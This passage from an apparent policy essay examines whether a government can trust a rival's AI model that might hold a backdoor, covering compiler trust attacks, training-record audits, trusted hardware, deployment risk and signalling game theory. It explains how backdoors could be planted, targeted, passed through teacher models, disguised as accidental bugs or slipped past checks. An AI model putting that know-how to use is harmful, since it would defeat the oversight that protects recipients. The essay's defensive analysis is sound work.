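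Even if the data and code are clean, the recipient doesn't know that the supplier used them to make this model, or that its tools did only what the code says. A famous lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system explains why the tools matter. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described an attack through the compiler, the program that turns the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs. It has three steps:

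1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles Unix's login program, it adds a password known only to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises when the compiler is compiling itself and puts both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source.

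Anyone who then reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But each new compiler is built with the old one, so it contains both changes, and the secret password keeps working. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, according to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010).

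For an AI model, the training data and code correspond to the source, the weights to the binary, and the training software and chips to the compiler. Altered training software could add poisoned examples during the run even if the dataset and published code contain none. Developers also use older models to write training text and grade answers. A backdoored older model might pass on its behaviour through text that looks harmless, as happened with the fondness for owls when the models shared a starting point. The recipient would then have to ask how the supplier made the older model, and any earlier models used to make that one.

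Wheeler counters Thompson's attack with a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its supposed source code and T the independent compiler, and write c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with X. The inspector first makes c(s, T). If the source is genuine, this program should behave just like A, though its binary code will differ because T generated it. The inspector then uses it to compile s again, which gives c(s, c(s, T)). This should be identical to A, bit for bit, because two compilers that behave alike have compiled the same source. If A contained Thompson's changes, the files would differ, because T would not have added them.

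The independent compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as the malicious behavior doesn't affect this compilation. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in a coordinated way. The check shows only that the source matches the binary, so someone still has to read the source.

Britain had trouble making that match when it inspected equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, at its own expense, where security-cleared British engineers examined its source code. The engineers could find flaws and assess the quality of Huawei's software, which they criticised harshly. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a standard encryption library. The centre's oversight board reported in 2019 that British security officials did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese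 state.

But Huawei's unusual openness still didn't let Britain rule out a backdoor. The engineers generally could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably produce the same binary from the same source. The board offered only limited assurance, and the centre couldn't vouch for products that did not exist yet. In 2020, after American sanctions forced Huawei to look for other chips, the government told operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

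Training is also hard to reproduce exactly, because small differences in how chips round and add numbers leave two runs with the same data and code with slightly different weights. Recent work may remove this obstacle. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists several systems that make training repeatable, and another, Hawkeye, that reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. Hawkeye would give a recipient something like Wheeler's second compiler, since the recipient could check the supplier's arithmetic on hardware of a completely different design. An ordinary processor is far too slow to repeat a whole training run, but it could check samples.

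### Records that the recipient can partly recompute

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as training the model, so researchers have looked for ways to check only part of it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the supplier hand over a transcript, which contains the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and snapshots of the weights taken along the way. The recipient picks a segment between two snapshots, W₀ and W₁, repeats the training from W₀, and gets its own version of the later snapshot, Ŵ₁. The error is

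‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

which is the gap between the two results as a share of the distance the weights moved. If the weights moved 100 units and the results are 2 units apart, the error is 2%. The recipient has to allow some error for hardware noise. If it allows too much, the supplier can hide a small push towards a backdoor in the margin, and if it allows too little, it will accuse honest suppliers.

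Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computation and that the recipient can apply to every segment. A model does slightly better for a while on text it has just trained on. The test measures memorisation of a document as the model's average error on unseen text minus its error on that document. This difference should jump at the first snapshot after the supplier claims to have used the document. If many documents show no jump, the supplier probably didn't train on them. The jump appeared in models of up to a billion weights and was clearer in the larger ones. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for training.

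A supplier could forge a transcript by passing off weights close to the finished model's as random starting weights, or by devising data that steers the training to the weights it wants. To prevent this, the supplier has to fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, in a way the recipient can verify. If the recipient also helps choose the random numbers, the supplier can't tamper with them to plant a backdoor, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on networks with random hidden layers. But all this has to be arranged before training begins, so it can't be done for a finished model.

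These methods are best at catching large lies about training data. Choi and colleagues accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one by only a few documents, and a saboteur may need only a few hundred. Liu and Sharma (2026) add in *Training Witnesses* that the memorisation test can show that a model trained on the declared data, but not that it trained on nothing else.

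Liu and Sharma's system records every update to the weights. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix to get a much smaller fingerprint, then adds the fingerprint to a signed chain of records that breaks if anyone alters it later. A cheat can't make small, local changes to the weights without changing the fingerprint. If a row has 10,000 weights and the fingerprint reduces it to 1,000 numbers, a change that leaves the fingerprint the same has to alter more than 1,000 of the weights. The system also repeats randomly chosen updates to check whether they follow the declared procedure, and the final weights have to match the last record.

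If the system repeats 1% of updates and the supplier falsifies 500 of them, the system has about a 0.7% chance of missing every false one. If the supplier falsifies only one, the chance of missing it is 99%. A single update in frontier training can cover thousands of documents, so 250 poisoned ones would fit, though one update may be too little to plant a lasting backdoor. The recipient can repeat more updates, but this takes more computation.

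The system slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory on a model of 2 billion weights, the largest Liu and Sharma tried. A model with a trillion weights is about 500 times larger. The bigger concern is that the practical version assumes the trainer can't forge or take apart a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machines. That assumption is reasonable for the system's intended users, researchers who want others to believe their results, but much weaker for a state, which could put an intelligence agency to work on the program for years.

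Proving a model clean could also expose the supplier's secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier sees the data and weights and can be trusted to protect them, but a rival would want to use what it learned. In principle, the supplier could avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to define and prototype such proofs for training. In one scheme, the supplier commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later ask questions about them. A defence ministry could learn how many documents mention it by name without seeing any of them.

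Such proofs are still far too slow for frontier models. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would take about a day per update, and frontier training needs at least tens of thousands of updates.

Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so a record of it is easier to check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a fine-tuning run into blocks by layer and step. A run with 100 layers and 10,000 steps might become 1,000 blocks of ten layers and 100 steps each. The trainer saves only what passes between blocks, and the verifier recomputes any blocks it chooses. *ReplayAudit* studies how to choose the parts most worth recomputing, using the trainer's sealed records of the model's error and the size of each update. These checks would help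 a recipient that paid a rival to adapt a model for it, but they don't show what the model contained before the adaptation.

A sound record of the whole training run would still practically rule out a signature check that someone built into the finished weights by hand. The remaining danger would be poison in the declared data, where the recipient can at least search for it. A supplier could therefore reduce suspicion considerably without proving that the model has no hidden behaviour.

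### Hardware that both sides trust

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way for a recipient to check a supplier's record without seeing any data or weights. The supplier gives the recipient only hashes of its files, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. The supplier then loads the files onto a neutral group of computers that both sides have agreed on. These computers compare the files with the hashes, run the recipient's checks, and send the recipient only the result.

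But each side has to trust the computers. The supplier fears they will leak its secrets, and the recipient fears they will approve any model. Designers of warhead inspections have worked on the same problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a full measurement of its radiation would reveal how the weapon works. The usual proposal is a device that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host won't accept the inspector's device in case it secretly records the measurement, and the inspector won't accept the host's in case it always shows green.

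The two sides could design the device together and make several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes others home to dismantle. Suppose the host makes ten, and the inspector uses one and dismantles three. The host's best plan for cheating is to rig two of the ten. There is then about a 13% chance that the inspector uses a rigged device and dismantles only unrigged ones, and a 53% chance that the inspector finds a rigged one. A state that cared about its reputation would probably not take that risk.

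The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, addressed a similar fear more simply. The observed country may inspect the aircraft and its sensors before the flight, or supply its own aircraft for the visitors to use (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

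Random selection helps with checking the chips in a neutral data centre, but not the model itself, because every copy of the weights would contain the same backdoor. Since close inspection destroys a chip, the two sides could buy 10,000 and inspect 100 chosen at random. If 3% of the chips were rigged, the chance of missing them all would be about 5%. A saboteur who rigged only a handful would probably escape detection, but the centre could repeat each calculation on several chips, so that a few bad ones would give different results from the rest.

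Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could also put a "verification backdoor" into a jointly developed checking system, which would let the rival fake compliance. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. The checking software can be public while the model files it checks stay secret.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that two rivals could build a data centre they both trust. They think states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the computations in one another's data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. That would be too late for a supplier that wanted to share a frontier model next year.

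### Joint training and sharing methods

A joint training run would let the recipient watch the model being made. Both sides could contribute data, choose the random numbers together, keep copies of everything and recompute each other's work. The supplier could then no longer alter the weights in private. But either side could still add poisoned documents to its share of the data, so both would now have to fear a backdoor.

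States have pooled resources for expensive projects before, including the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, and Harack and colleagues think such agreements can be verified today. But members usually check only that nobody misuses the shared resources. They don't normally have to worry that another member's contribution contains something hidden. Bucknall and colleagues list tampering with shared infrastructure among the risks of working with a rival. A joint project could also be too slow, since ITER was nine years behind schedule when they wrote.

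By the end of a joint training run, the recipient would know most of the supplier's training methods. A supplier willing to reveal that much could instead teach those methods and let the recipient train a model alone, so that the recipient would have no foreign weights to inspect.

Similarly, in the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Soviet engineers could use the idea to build their own locks, so they didn't have to match source code to a finished product, as the British engineers did with Huawei, or trust a foreign measuring device, as a warhead inspector might.

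RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) credits earlier contact between American and Soviet experts with making this possible, and notes that a lack of such contact hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks, which could increase the overall risk.

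AI methods are harder to share safely. RAND points out that many techniques for making models safer also make them more capable or have other uses. Training on human ratings, for example, can teach a model whatever values the trainer prefers. RAND therefore suggests that the United States might do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting with China. This would protect American secrets, but it would not give China anything comparable to a frontier model.

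A method can also contain a trap. In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted the weakness. The researchers could find the problem because the method was public and short. A recipient of AI methods should replace anything it doesn't understand, such as a supplied dataset or set of starting weights, with its own.

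Methods are also of little use to a recipient that lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A country that could train a frontier model after a few months of advice might gladly accept this offer, but one that needs a finished model would still have to rely on partial proofs.

Premise 4, that the supplier cannot prove a model has no hidden behaviour, therefore holds for any frontier model finished today. Better records and a trusted data centre could make this premise much less important within several years, if suppliers start keeping the records before they train.

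### How exposure grows with use

The recipient can't get the model's value without exposing itself to harm (premise 5), but the same is true of a domestic model that makes unintentional mistakes. The useful question is how quickly the risk grows as the recipient gives the model more to do.

An isolated machine that answers typed questions is the safest arrangement. Since the supplier can't contact it, a trigger would have to arrive in the text that officials give it. Officials should therefore be careful with text the supplier may have written. A foreign ministry that used a rival's model to summarise the rival's diplomatic notes would give the supplier an easy way to activate a backdoor.

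The remaining danger is that officials will act on a bad answer, which is more likely when the answer is hard to check. If the model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can verify every step, and the model's origin hardly matters. If it proposes a railway timetable, a program can confirm that no two trains need the same track at the same time, though the timetable may be slower than the best possible one. If it summarises 300 pages for a minister, someone has to read all 300 to know what it left out. Isolation is also inconvenient, because staff have to move text in and out by hand and the model can't look up anything new.

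Code that people review can do more damage, because it runs on real systems long after the model has written it. Suppose a ministry wants a million lines of code, which would take 50 programmers a year to write by hand. If a reviewer checks 100 lines an hour and works 1,700 hours a year, six reviewers can check it all in a year. With two reviewers for every line, the ministry needs 12 people and still saves about three-quarters of the labour. But if finding subtle security flaws slows them to 20 lines an hour, it needs 59 people, more than it would take to write the code by hand.

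Reviewers can also miss flaws. If the model plants ten flaws and a reviewer finds each with 90% probability, the chance of finding all ten is only 35%. A second, equally skilled reviewer raises it to 90%, if the two don't tend to miss the same flaws. One surviving flaw may be enough for the supplier, and the flaws in Booz Allen's trials often looked like correct code. The ministry could limit the damage by using the model for its public website and not for its encryption software, but then the model wouldn't help where the ministry most needs good programmers.

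An agent that can run commands and change systems poses a far greater risk. It encounters more possible triggers and may act before anyone sees what it has done. With internet access, it can also send secrets to the supplier or fetch new instructions. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and officials spent 20 seconds approving each one, approval would take about 56 hours a day, or seven people working full time.

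The ministry could instead let the agent read files but not change them, or let it work only on a copy of the system with no outside connection. The agent could still prepare a repair for an engineer to install in the morning, but it couldn't fix a fault itself at 3 a.m., and much of an agent's value lies in doing such work without supervision. Premise 5 is therefore strongest for agents in sensitive systems and weakest for isolated models whose answers are easy to check.

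### What the adoption of Chinese models shows

Many companies have already accepted some exposure. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese internet company Rakuten built its Rakuten AI 3.0 on a DeepSeek model, and Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Open weights like these don't come with a training record that a customer could recompute.

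These companies seem to find the models worth the risk, so premise 5 can't be true of every recipient and every use. Airbnb's case is the easiest to understand, because a customer-service agent that goes wrong might issue bad refunds or leak bookings, and the company would probably notice. Cursor's exposure is greater because its model writes code for other firms, and Cursor doesn't bear all of the risk. If a hidden flaw ended up in a defence contractor's software, most of the damage would fall on the contractor and its government. A company's willingness to use a model is therefore weak evidence that a ministry should.

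The companies also chose models that anyone can download, which gives them some protection that a private transfer wouldn't. Researchers anywhere can examine the same file and publish what they find. If 200 groups each had an independent 2% chance of finding a backdoor, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 98%. The groups aren't fully independent, because many run the same scanners and try the same questions, but even 20 independent approaches would together have a 33% chance. A developer caught with a backdoor in a public model could lose customers in every country.

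A public release also makes it harder to plant a backdoor that works reliably against one ministry, because the developer doesn't know who will use the model, what they will ask it or how they will retrain it. The developer could still use a trigger that selects the target, as the contractors' naming style does in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. Researchers who never tried that style would not see the backdoor.

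In a private transfer, the supplier can find out how the recipient plans to use the model and tailor a backdoor to that use. Only the recipient's engineers inspect the model, and if they find something, the supplier's other customers may never hear of it. The recipient can reduce these risks by insisting on weights that the supplier has already published and comparing hashes to confirm that it received the same file. Recipients could also compare hashes with one another to check that none of them got a special version.

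A supplier would probably choose a private transfer, however, because it didn't want to publish the model. Harack and colleagues consider the sender's fear of misuse the main limit on agreements to transfer AI resources, and a government would want to keep a frontier model off the internet if it could help criminals carry out cyberattacks. The public couldn't inspect such a model, so the recipient would need the supplier's records or strict limits on use even more.

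## Whether a model that may hold a backdoor can still signal good intent

The two governments that agreed to share AI wanted to ease the race between them. If one gave the other its best model, that might help even if the recipient hardly used it, because a state bent on dominance would presumably keep such a model for itself, so the gift would suggest good intent. The possibility of a backdoor makes the gift weaker evidence, since a hostile state might share the model because it expects to benefit from the backdoor.

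### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that reveals something about the person or state doing it, because a different kind of person or state would not find it worth doing. The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, an employer can't tell able applicants, who are worth 2 to the firm, from less able ones, who are worth 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs an able applicant 0.5 and a less able one 1.

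Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able applicant spends 0.75 on education to earn 1 more. A less able applicant would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so he doesn't, and the employer can judge ability by education. If the employer asked for only 0.8 units, both kinds of applicant would get that much education and the employer would learn nothing. A signal therefore works only if an impostor would lose more by sending it than he would gain from being believed.

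The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways a government can make its messages credible. It can sink costs by spending something it won't get back, such as the money needed to mobilise troops. It can also tie its hands, which means arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for abandoning. A supplier that gives a rival a model does both. Strengthening the rival is a sunk cost, and because the supplier gives the model under its own name, it will suffer if the recipient finds sabotage.

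Fearon wrote mainly about threats. Andrew Kydd applied costly signals to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which discusses the end of the Cold War at length. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leadership that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, and so would have been far less willing to withdraw them than a leadership with no such plans. Western governments therefore had good reason to find the withdrawal reassuring.

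A frontier model without a backdoor could reassure a rival in the same way. But a supplier can use a backdoored model against the state that accepts it, which Gorbachev could not do to the West with the tanks he withdrew.

### A worked example with invented payoffs

The payoffs in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Any supplier loses 10 by giving away the model. If the recipient takes the gift as a sign of good intent, a benign supplier gains 15 because it wants lasting cooperation, while a hostile one gains only 5 from a temporary easing of suspicion. Without backdoors, the benign supplier would have a net gain of 5 and the hostile one a net loss of 5. Only benign suppliers would give, so the recipient could safely infer good intent.

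Now suppose the hostile supplier can plant a backdoor that is worth 30 to it if it works and costs it 40 if the recipient discovers it. Let u be the chance that the recipient uses the model for work the backdoor could affect, and d the chance that it then discovers the backdoor. The hostile supplier's expected gain from giving is

−10 + 5 + u(30(1 − d) − 40d) = −5 + u(30 − 70d).

If the recipient is certain to use the model, the hostile supplier's gain from giving it is 25 − 70d, where d is the chance of discovery. This is positive whenever d is below about 36%. With a 10% chance of discovery, the hostile supplier gains 18, more than three times what the benign supplier gains. Both would then give, so the recipient would learn nothing about intent from the gift. If the recipient never uses the model, the backdoor is worthless and the hostile supplier loses 5 by giving, so the gift is reassuring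 again.

The table shows the minimum chance of discovery needed to deter the hostile supplier at different levels of use. The last column assumes that inspectors can find the backdoor even in a model that no ministry uses, so the supplier's expected loss from discovery stays the same however little the recipient uses the model.

| Chance that the recipient uses the model | Chance of discovery needed, if the backdoor can come to light only in use | Chance of discovery needed, if inspectors can find it regardless |
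| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 29% | 18% |
| 25% | 14% | 5% |
| 17% or less | None | None |

Detection therefore doesn't have to be perfect to restore the signal. A detector that caught two in five backdoors would be nearly useless for clearing a model for use by a defence ministry, but it would deter the hostile supplier in this example from sharing its model.

A supplier is deterred from planting a backdoor only if it thinks the backdoor is likely enough to be discovered. A supplier whose model has already passed the published scanners may put that chance near zero. A secret detector deters only suppliers who suspect it exists. A recipient would therefore benefit from letting rivals know that its inspectors are good without revealing how they work.

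A recipient can also restore the signal by using the model less. A government that keeps the model in an isolated laboratory gains little capability from it, but learns more about the supplier's intentions than one that installs it in every ministry. This works only if the supplier expects the restraint to last. A hostile supplier that thinks officials will use the model more widely within a year because it is convenient will plant the backdoor and wait.

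Quarantine can also reduce the supplier's loss too much for the gift to signal good intent. The supplier loses 10 by giving the model, partly because the model strengthens its rival, and a model confined to a laboratory strengthens the rival less. If quarantine reduced the loss to 4, a hostile supplier would come out 1 ahead by giving even a clean model, so the gift would no longer separate the two kinds of supplier. For the signal to survive quarantine, the supplier must give up something valuable however little the recipient uses the model. It might do so if the recipient's engineers could study the weights and learn how to build better models of their own.

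The chance of discovery needed to deter a hostile supplier also depends heavily on the stakes. If a working backdoor were worth 300 instead of 30, as it might be shortly before a war, that chance would have to reach 87% for a supplier that expected full use. If instead the supplier stood to lose 400 from discovery rather than 40, a 6% chance would be enough. A benign supplier could therefore make its gift more convincing by agreeing to a larger penalty, such as losing a large deposit held by a third country if independent experts found a backdoor. A hostile supplier would find that promise much more expensive, provided that it expected the experts to have some chance of success.

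A hostile supplier could instead send clean models first and save the backdoor for later. Each clean model leaves it 5 worse off and an undetectable backdoored one gains it 25, so it could send four clean models and still come out ahead. Six clean models in a row would be good evidence of benign intent at these stakes, but if the backdoor were worth 300, it would take 60.

### Fearful recipients, insurance and deniable flaws

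The example treats the benign supplier's reward for giving as fixed at 15, but a supplier gains little from a gift that convinces no one. Suppose the reward is instead 15 multiplied by the recipient's confidence in the supplier's good faith. Giving is then worthwhile only if the recipient ends up more than two-thirds confident. If the recipient starts at 50% and knows that a hostile supplier would give too, its confidence stays at 50% after the gift. The benign supplier would gain 7.5 and lose 10 by giving, so it keeps its model.

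Only hostile suppliers would then have a reason to give. A recipient who realizes this will assume that any model it is given has a backdoor, even a clean one, and will refuse to use it, so hostile suppliers will have no reason to give either. Probably nobody will share anything, although a benign supplier and the recipient would both have been better off sharing a clean model that the recipient trusted.

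A benign supplier also has to worry about false accusations. If a false accusation reduced its payoff by 40, sharing the model would leave it worse off whenever the chance of being falsely accused exceeded 12.5%. Microsoft's tests of its scanner were too small to rule out a false-alarm rate above 12.5%. A recipient that wants other states to share models with it should therefore publish evidence with any public accusation, which China did not do over the H20 chip.

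Even a real backdoor doesn't prove hostility, because a benign supplier has reason to want protection against misuse when it gives a powerful model to a rival. It might plant a hidden control that makes the model refuse to help attack the supplier's power grid, or one that disables stolen copies.

Governments want this kind of control over AI. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes American export directives as an effective kill switch for the country's models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that one such order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because foreign adversaries might get around its safeguards. Such an order can work while the company hosts the model. A government that hands over the weights loses this power, but a backdoor would let it keep some of it.

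Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of hostile suppliers and 30% of benign ones would plant a backdoor. A recipient that started at even odds and then found one should put the chance of hostility at about 73%. It would learn more by working out what the backdoor does. A supplier that only wants insurance needs the model to refuse or to stop, and has no use for a function that leaks secrets or weakens code. But the recipient can't safely ignore a backdoor planted as insurance, because a supplier that can stop the model could shut down a rival's tax system in a crisis, and a later, less friendly government would inherit that ability.

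The supplier could avoid the misunderstanding by declaring its controls before the handover. This would make them less useful, because the recipient could try to remove them through training. But it would also make any undeclared control much stronger evidence of bad faith.

A hostile supplier may also face a smaller penalty for discovery than the example assumes, because it can call the backdoor an accidental flaw. Outsiders may be unable to disprove this, just as Booz Allen's trials couldn't show whether anyone had intended Qwen3-Coder's extra flaws. If half of all discovered backdoors pass for accidents and carry no penalty, the expected penalty falls from 40 to 20, and the chance of discovery needed under full use rises from 36% to 50%. A hostile supplier therefore has another reason to prefer subtle bugs to a crude trigger phrase, which would be hard to explain away.

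### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, and at the Geneva summit in 1985 he offered to share it with the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find the offer credible and feared that an effective shield would allow the United States to strike first.

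They met again in Reykjavik in October 1986 and almost agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Reagan repeated his offer to share the results, and Gorbachev answered, "I don't believe you're going to share it," according to a New York Times account cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*. He also pointed out that the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union.

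Reagan may well have been sincere, but his offer was a poor signal. He was promising a technology that didn't exist yet, so he gave up nothing at the time, and a hostile president could have made the same promise just as easily. The promise also bound no one, since a later president would probably have been in office by the time there was a shield to share. Gorbachev sensibly judged the promise by what the United States was already withholding when much less was at stake.

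A supplier that delivers a model's weights is more convincing than Reagan was when he offered to share a missile shield with the Soviet Union, because the supplier has already made the sacrifice and can't take the weights back. But if the United States had delivered a working shield, Soviet engineers would have had the same problem as a ministry with a rival's model. The shield would have depended on an enormous amount of American software, and the engineers would have had to make sure it would still work on the day of an American attack.

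Sharing would not have removed all of Gorbachev's other fears. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling Reagan in another conversation that the systems being developed under SDI could have uses other than defence.

American and Soviet documents that the National Security Archive published twenty years after the Reykjavik summit suggest that a deal there would have required "an exceptional level of trust", which neither side had yet developed. Fourteen months after the summit, the two leaders signed a treaty to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. This required much less trust, because inspections let each side check that the other was destroying its missiles. The recipient of a model has no comparable way to check that the model is free of backdoors.

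### What the United States and China now offer or withhold

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have offered the other a frontier model as a gesture of good intent. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, giving everyone access, including Americans. But this reveals little about the Chinese state's intentions, because the companies have their own reasons to publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says open releases have won the companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at some cost in revenue.

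China may now restrict such transfers. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, the draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model meets any one of three conditions:

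- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth as much computation. Four models had passed the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ban would cover models trained on what China classes as "core data", and high-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A foreign government might especially want those agents, but it would also have more reason to fear them than other models.

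The draft exempts technology that is already public, and developers may be able to get automatic licences for open-source releases. Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model through an app or online service, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft would therefore restrict the option a suspicious recipient would prefer, which is to run the model on its own machines.

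The limits were still a draft in late November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October. JT&N counts licensing weights to foreign users as such a transfer.

A licensing system could make the gift of a model better evidence of the giver's intent. If the Chinese government had to approve each transfer of a frontier model, the government would find it harder to blame a backdoor on the company that made the model. Approval would also show that Beijing was willing to accept what it would lose by giving the model away. But the review would give officials a chance to demand changes to the model before it left the country.

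Some Chinese developers have become more cautious. In November Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models. A developer that openly removes a dangerous ability gets some of the protection of a hidden control without leaving a secret for the recipient to discover.

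The United States is restricting access too. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. American suppliers will need permission to sell advanced chips to these centres if the Chinese companies can use more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese buyers had ordered few, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

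Both countries are also rejecting AI models that the other already offers. American agencies are removing DeepSeek, and according to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of security flaws that they say allow American surveillance.

The two governments have nonetheless begun to discuss AI safety. Earlier talks in Geneva in May 2024 did not continue after the American administration changed. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and officials held a first session that September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and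 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement may help prevent misunderstandings, but it isn't a costly signal, because a state that intended to ignore it could have agreed just as easily.

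Asia Society identifies a more practical obstacle to the talks, which is that neither country has an agency with both the technical skill to evaluate a frontier model and the authority to act on the results. The American body with the most expertise, CAISI, can only make recommendations, and in June administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. The same weakness would make a gift of a model less reassuring, because a hostile supplier has less to fear from a recipient without strong inspectors.

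Exchanging testing methods could help both countries build that skill, and each would give away much less than by handing over a model. But the two governments have good reason to share only their tests for dangerous abilities and keep their best backdoor detectors secret.
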